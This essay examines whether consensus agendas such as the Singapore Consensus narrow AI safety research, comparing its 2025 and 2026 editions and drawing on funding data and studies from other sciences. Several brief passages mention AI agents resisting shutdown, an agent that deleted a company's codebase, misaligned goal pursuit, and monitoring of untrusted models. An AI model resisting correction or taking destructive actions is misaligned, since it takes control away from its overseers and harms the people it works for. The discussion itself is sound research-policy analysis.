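One complaint is that a shared intellectual background leads to correlated mistakes. Many early AI safety researchers came to the subject through the same few writers, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Newcomers who hadn't absorbed the basic premises struggled to get a hearing, so a mistake in those premises could last a long time. Ben Garfinkel, for instance, argued that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI abilities conflated a jump to human-level AI with a jump from there to superintelligence. In the example of the 100 researchers, a field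 may look like the 0.68 case when it is really the 0.58 case, with people spread over many projects that would all fail for the same reason.

The evidence for this complaint is mostly personal impressions. Many leading researchers, including Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, and some people started work on safety before reading either. The complaint might even count in favour of the Singapore Consensus, since a meeting of people from a dozen or so countries may well bring in a wider range of starting points. But the draft began as a merger of existing frameworks, so any assumption they shared could have gone straight into it.

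Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, suggested spreading research across different assumptions. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble today's tend to run experiments on current models, and those who don't tend to work from first principles. MIRI was then known for agent foundations, theoretical research on how idealised goal-directed agents reason, modify themselves and accept correction. Krakovna called its research somewhat controversial but thought it valuable because no other group was working from the same combination of assumptions. A list of topics makes this variety harder to achieve, because ten teams could each take a different topic and all assume that future AI will work much like today's.

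A second argument is that the field is too young to know which approaches are best. Advocates of "neglected approaches" think researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ways to make AI safe, and that the popular methods may be the best only among similar methods. They want researchers to try many more ideas that sound far-fetched, such as working out how the brain produces empathy and building something similar into AI systems.

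If thirty projects are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. But all thirty might depend on one assumption that has only a 10% chance of being true, and each might have a 20% chance of working if it is. Each project would still have a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10%. Thirty projects that borrow from brain science could easily share an assumption like this, so a set of neglected projects isn't necessarily diverse.

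A third argument is about how funders judge proposals, and it has become more pressing as money for AI safety has grown. As money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from paying for bad projects to missing good ones because they don't fit the application form. Funders have to justify their decisions, so they prefer proposals with clear outcomes that they can compare in advance. They will tend to reject projects whose value becomes visible only once the work is under way, and each rejection will look reasonable. One remedy is regranting, in which a foundation gives small budgets to individuals with varied tastes and lets them choose what to fund. This argument is hard to test because most rejected projects never happen.

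A consensus agenda could make this third problem worse. An official defending a grant could point to a published list of priorities, but would have nothing similar to cite for a project that wasn't on it. This is an inference about how officials behave, and it would apply equally to a list written by a single foundation.

### Convergence and short timelines

Researchers may also agree because they have found the same obstacle. John Wentworth, a theorist of AI alignment, has said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where the concepts that people use to divide up the world come from. When several people reach the same problem from different starting points, the problem is probably real, and it would make little sense to move one of them to another problem for the sake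 of diversity.

Such agreement is stronger evidence when the researchers reached it more independently. Three people who have been reading each other's work for years are more like the people announcing marbles than like three separate witnesses. Even when researchers have good reason to agree on which approach is best, they still need to decide how many people should pursue it. All 100 researchers in the example could correctly believe that A is better than B and still get better results if some of them worked on B. They could also agree on what the obstacle is and try different ways around it.

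The other reply is that there may not be time to explore. If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, research that takes a decade to produce results is worth little, and people working on unlikely ideas are not doing work that could help now. Kitcher allows for this in a second model, where one of two rival theories is true. If everyone works on the favoured theory, the community gains *u*₁ if that theory is right and loses *u*₁ if it is wrong. If people split between the theories, they have a probability *p* of finding out which is true, and finding out is worth a smaller amount, *u*₂.

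If the favourite has a 60% chance of being right and *p* is 0.5, backing the favourite is worth 0.6*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₁, or 0.2*u*₁, and splitting is worth 0.5*u*₂. Splitting is better unless *u*₁ is more than 2.5 times *u*₂. Short timelines strengthen the case for backing the favourite, because an answer that arrives late may be worth very little. If the favourite has a 90% chance of being right, backing it is worth 0.8*u*₁, and the community should concentrate on it whatever the timeline.

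The case for concentrating research depends on confidence in the chosen approaches as well as urgency. For people who think the field is too young to know its best approaches, short timelines may be a reason to try several at once, since there would be no time to try a second after the first had failed. This reasoning favours projects that could produce something useful within a few years, but does little to support the slowest theoretical work.

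## Have the agendas so far narrowed the field?

The second edition of the *Singapore Consensus* is no shorter than the first, but it gives less attention to slow theoretical work. The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) described several approaches that most of the field does not pursue. The second (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept some of these and added a good deal of new material, mostly about harms that people can already see. Several of the cuts were to research on systems that nobody has built yet.

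### What happened to the minority approaches

Four approaches are worth following from one edition to the next. Corrigibility research looks for ways to make a powerful AI agent let an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. This is difficult because an agent can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. The 2025 drafters grouped this work with agent foundations. Guaranteed safety by design aims for systems that provably meet their specification, or meet it with a known probability. "Scientist AI", proposed by Bengio and others, is a system with no goals of its own. It estimates whether an agent's next action would break a safety rule and blocks the action if it probably would. In an assistance game, the AI doesn't know exactly what its user wants and has to learn it along the way.

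The table shows what became of them, along with three other topics that changed.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | Own paragraph | Gone |
| Guaranteed safety by design | Own subsection with three research programmes | Part of one paragraph on verification |
| Scientist AI | Short entry | Kept almost word for word |
| Assistance games | One sentence | Kept, with a new caveat |
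| Systems trained to lack agency | One of three ways to avoid hazardous capabilities | Replaced by confining agents to sandboxes |
| Model organisms (AI systems given a known flaw, to test safety methods on) | Own subsection | Gone |
| Targeted model editing | Own subsection | Passing mentions |

The loss of corrigibility research is the clearest case of narrowing. The 2026 agenda still treats resistance to shutdown as something to test for, and its companion report on agents recommends kill switches that an agent cannot tamper with. But securing a kill switch is a different project from building an agent that has no reason to tamper with it. The companion report also explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals, which are the kind of agents corrigibility research was meant for.

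The change to the entry on non-agentic AI is easier to miss. The 2025 agenda listed techniques for training AI that doesn't act autonomously. The matching 2026 entry is about limiting what an agent can do to the outside world, and gives the example of an agent that deleted a software company's codebase in July 2025. Sandboxes that limit agents are useful, and a developer can install one today, but relying on them assumes that people will build agents. The original idea remains mainly in Scientist AI, where a non-agentic system guards an agentic one.

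Guaranteed safety now gets less space but has not been dropped. The 2025 drafters described three programmes: turning what a model has learned into verified code, building verifiable models of how an AI affects its surroundings, and assembling systems from small verified parts. One sentence now covers all three, and the drafters add that current methods are not common or practical for the most advanced systems. The caveat on assistance games raises a research question more than it lowers their priority. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user's "true goals" are hard to define if the user's preferences are incomplete or the AI can change them.

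Despite these losses, the 2026 edition has new sections on open-weight models, AI agents and interactions among many agents. It also includes some ideas that are hardly mainstream. One is gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose control of their institutions by handing it to AI in many small steps, even if no AI system rebels. Another is the use of methods from psychology to study models' "personas", for which the edition cites a post on the online forum LessWrong alongside academic papers.

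The drafters also question some popular research areas. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the field's best-known research programmes, but they write that it is unclear how much practical value it offers beyond simpler methods. They warn that scalable oversight (techniques that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones) could help developers build AI that people can't reliably monitor.

### Too broad or too narrow?

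Some people who worry mainly about existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) think the list is too broad to guide anyone. They object that most of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition are unrelated to that risk and that the proposals are too general. They raised these objections in informal online discussion after little more than a skim of the headings, so this is not a worked-out critique.

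The claim that "most" of the seven headings are irrelevant to extinction is half right. Child safety, mental health and the reliability of agents in the economy are not about extinction. Loss of control plainly is, and the drafters' aims for biological security include preventing pandemic-scale threats. Cyber misuse and open-weight models could be counted as relevant or not. Whether "most" is accurate depends on how seriously the reader takes engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks.

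The list is also more specific in some places than in others. On open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, a number researchers can try to beat. Other goals, such as "improving AI literacy", give researchers very little to start from.

As an alternative, bpomo asks in the forum thread *bpomo's shortform* whether the field should hold a smaller, "very exclusive" conference to produce something like the 23 unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out around 1900. Such a list would probably be sharper, but if funders followed it, it would also narrow the field more than the Singapore list does, because fewer people would have chosen fewer problems. Hilbert also drew up his problems himself, without needing other mathematicians to agree.

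The opposite criticism is that people frame AI safety too narrowly around extreme risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that this framing puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. They don't discuss the Singapore documents, so their argument applies to those documents only by extension.

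Their evidence is a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for work that combined AI or machine-learning terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and closed the search on 1 November 2023. That gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risks they addressed:

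| Type of risk | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% |
| Misspecified systems | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration (a system doing harm while it learns by trial and error) | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% |

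The counts add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. The smallest group contains the few papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with theoretical work on corrigibility and self-modifying agents.

These figures show that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. They are weaker evidence about how people who identify with AI safety spend their time. A search for "robust" will find many papers on ordinary classifiers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum discussion, where much of the work on extreme risk first appears. Their search ended before most of the recent growth in research on language models.

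The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus devotes whole policy areas to sexual deepfakes and to chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, so it can't fairly be criticized for focusing on extreme risk. Noise, unsafe exploration and changing conditions account for 44% of the risk labels in the review but get little space in either edition, which suggests a different kind of narrowness. This is partly because the drafters chose to cover general-purpose AI. An engineer working on safe learning for industrial robots will find many kinds of harm on the list but little about their own problem.

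### How a long list can still narrow a field

Readers can miss a topic even when it is on the list. The 2026 edition opens with a summary of critical priorities and several pages of notes for policymakers, and a busy official may read no further. Of the four minority approaches, only the idea behind Scientist AI appears in those notes, as "non-agentic AI systems" that serve as guardrails. Assistance games and guaranteed safety come later, in the technical chapters.

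The starting material matters too. Of the thirteen frameworks that the 2025 drafters merged, five came from large AI companies or government bodies. Another was a paper in *Science* whose authors included Bengio, Yao and Dawn Song, all of whom have helped steer the Consensus. The others were mostly academic surveys, so the draft drew on more than corporate priorities. But an idea with no large organisation or well-known survey behind it could enter only through comments on an existing text. The 2026 drafters again mention "recent research prioritisation frameworks" but don't name them, which makes their starting point harder to check.

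A search for broad agreement then filters the draft. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement among contributors and some productive disagreement, but they don't describe the disagreement beyond acknowledging that not all contributors agree on how to rank the objectives. A short appendix of minority views would have added a few pages, and funders could have used it to find work that most contributors doubted.

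The steering committee has been stable while the wider group has changed. The 2025 edition names 113 people, and about 35 of them appear again in 2026. All eight members of the 2025 committee returned, compared with about a quarter of everyone else. The committee also gained six members, four of whom had contributed the year before. Because it now includes all four IDAIS founders, agreement between these editions and the IDAIS documents doesn't give a funder two independent endorsements.

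The organisers have asked for criticism. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* is an invitation from Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to a workshop in Singapore on what was working and what was missing in the 2025 priorities. It listed 38 people as attending, and the hosts had to approve each registration. But the hosts were already close to the project. Concordia AI's Brian Tse sits on the 2026 steering committee, and Safe AI Forum organises IDAIS.

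Contributors outside the committee were in some ways more varied at the second meeting. Google DeepMind went from four contributors to one. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had no listed contributors in 2025 and one each in 2026. India's electronics and IT ministry and the UN Development Programme also joined.

One possible explanation for the cuts is the change in contributors. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the institute known for agent foundations, contributed in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. Neither is David Dalrymple, another 2025 contributor, who is listed first on the main paper on guaranteed safety. Bengio is on both committees, and his Scientist AI proposal was kept.

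But the explanation doesn't fit every case. Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark co-wrote the guaranteed safety paper and sit on the steering committee, but that section still shrank. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is also missing from the 2026 list, yet the approach he helped develop, in which trusted weaker models monitor an untrusted stronger one, remains. People miss conferences for many reasons, and the lists don't show who was invited and declined.

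### Is the decentralised field more varied?

The cuts would matter less if researchers and funders, left to themselves, reliably continued to work on and fund the neglected approaches. The field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, but if the total is roughly right, a few hiring decisions at large companies can noticeably change what the field studies.

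Philanthropic money has been even more concentrated. At the end of 2024, the writer Benjamin Todd attributed more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety to Good Ventures, which gave through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). That share may well have changed as new donors have arrived. Researchers can also apply for government and company money, including through the UK's pooled Alignment Project. Still, for much of the field's history, a small team at one foundation could decide whether an unusual project outside the companies went ahead, even though the field was nominally decentralised.

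In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend over five months. The Singapore committee, which had no money to give out, finished its first report three months later. If a published list of topics can narrow a field, Open Philanthropy's was far more likely to do so, and no international meeting had to approve it. But 21 areas is a fairly wide spread for one funder, so research can stay varied even when funding is concentrated.

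Companies leave more predictable gaps. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They identified three approaches on which the companies had published little or nothing and had no strong incentive to do more: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

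A consensus agenda ought to be most useful for gaps like these, but its record so far is mixed. All three approaches were in the 2025 edition, where Song and colleagues cited the survey's finding that model organisms were underrepresented. In the 2026 edition, multi-agent safety gained its own section, safety by design shrank, and model organisms disappeared. Companies may have taken up some of this work since the survey ended, which would be a good reason to drop it, but the 2026 drafters give no reason for removing model organisms, which they had called neglected a year earlier.

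### Evidence from other sciences

Even a well-funded list may not move many established researchers. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health, which lets scientists propose their own topics in most of its competitions but also calls for work on particular subjects. Myers examined how scientists' responses to these calls varied with the subject's distance from their previous work and the money on offer. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. The targeted grants did attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

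If biomedical researchers are this hard to move with grants, a document that offers no grants is unlikely to draw many senior researchers away from unusual projects. The comparison probably overstates how hard it is to move people in AI safety, who can often switch topics without replacing laboratory equipment. It is also a poor guide to newcomers, who are numerous because the field doubled in three years. A student with no previous work to abandon may well choose a topic from a list. Any narrowing caused by the Singapore Consensus should therefore appear first in the topics new researchers choose.

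Prominent people can also shape a field without publishing an agenda. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

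Few of the stars had enough control over journals or grants to block rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field, and they found it harder to enter where the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group.

This is the best evidence for worrying about a small organising circle, since it suggests that eminent people can discourage newcomers without meaning to. But 8% is a modest effect, and it comes from established areas of biomedicine. AI safety is younger and draws people from many disciplines, and its leading figures publicly disagree about basic questions. The stars in the study also became prominent in a system where scientists mostly chose their own topics. Bengio and Russell would still be influential without the Singapore meeting, so abolishing the list would not remove any deterrent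 effect they have.
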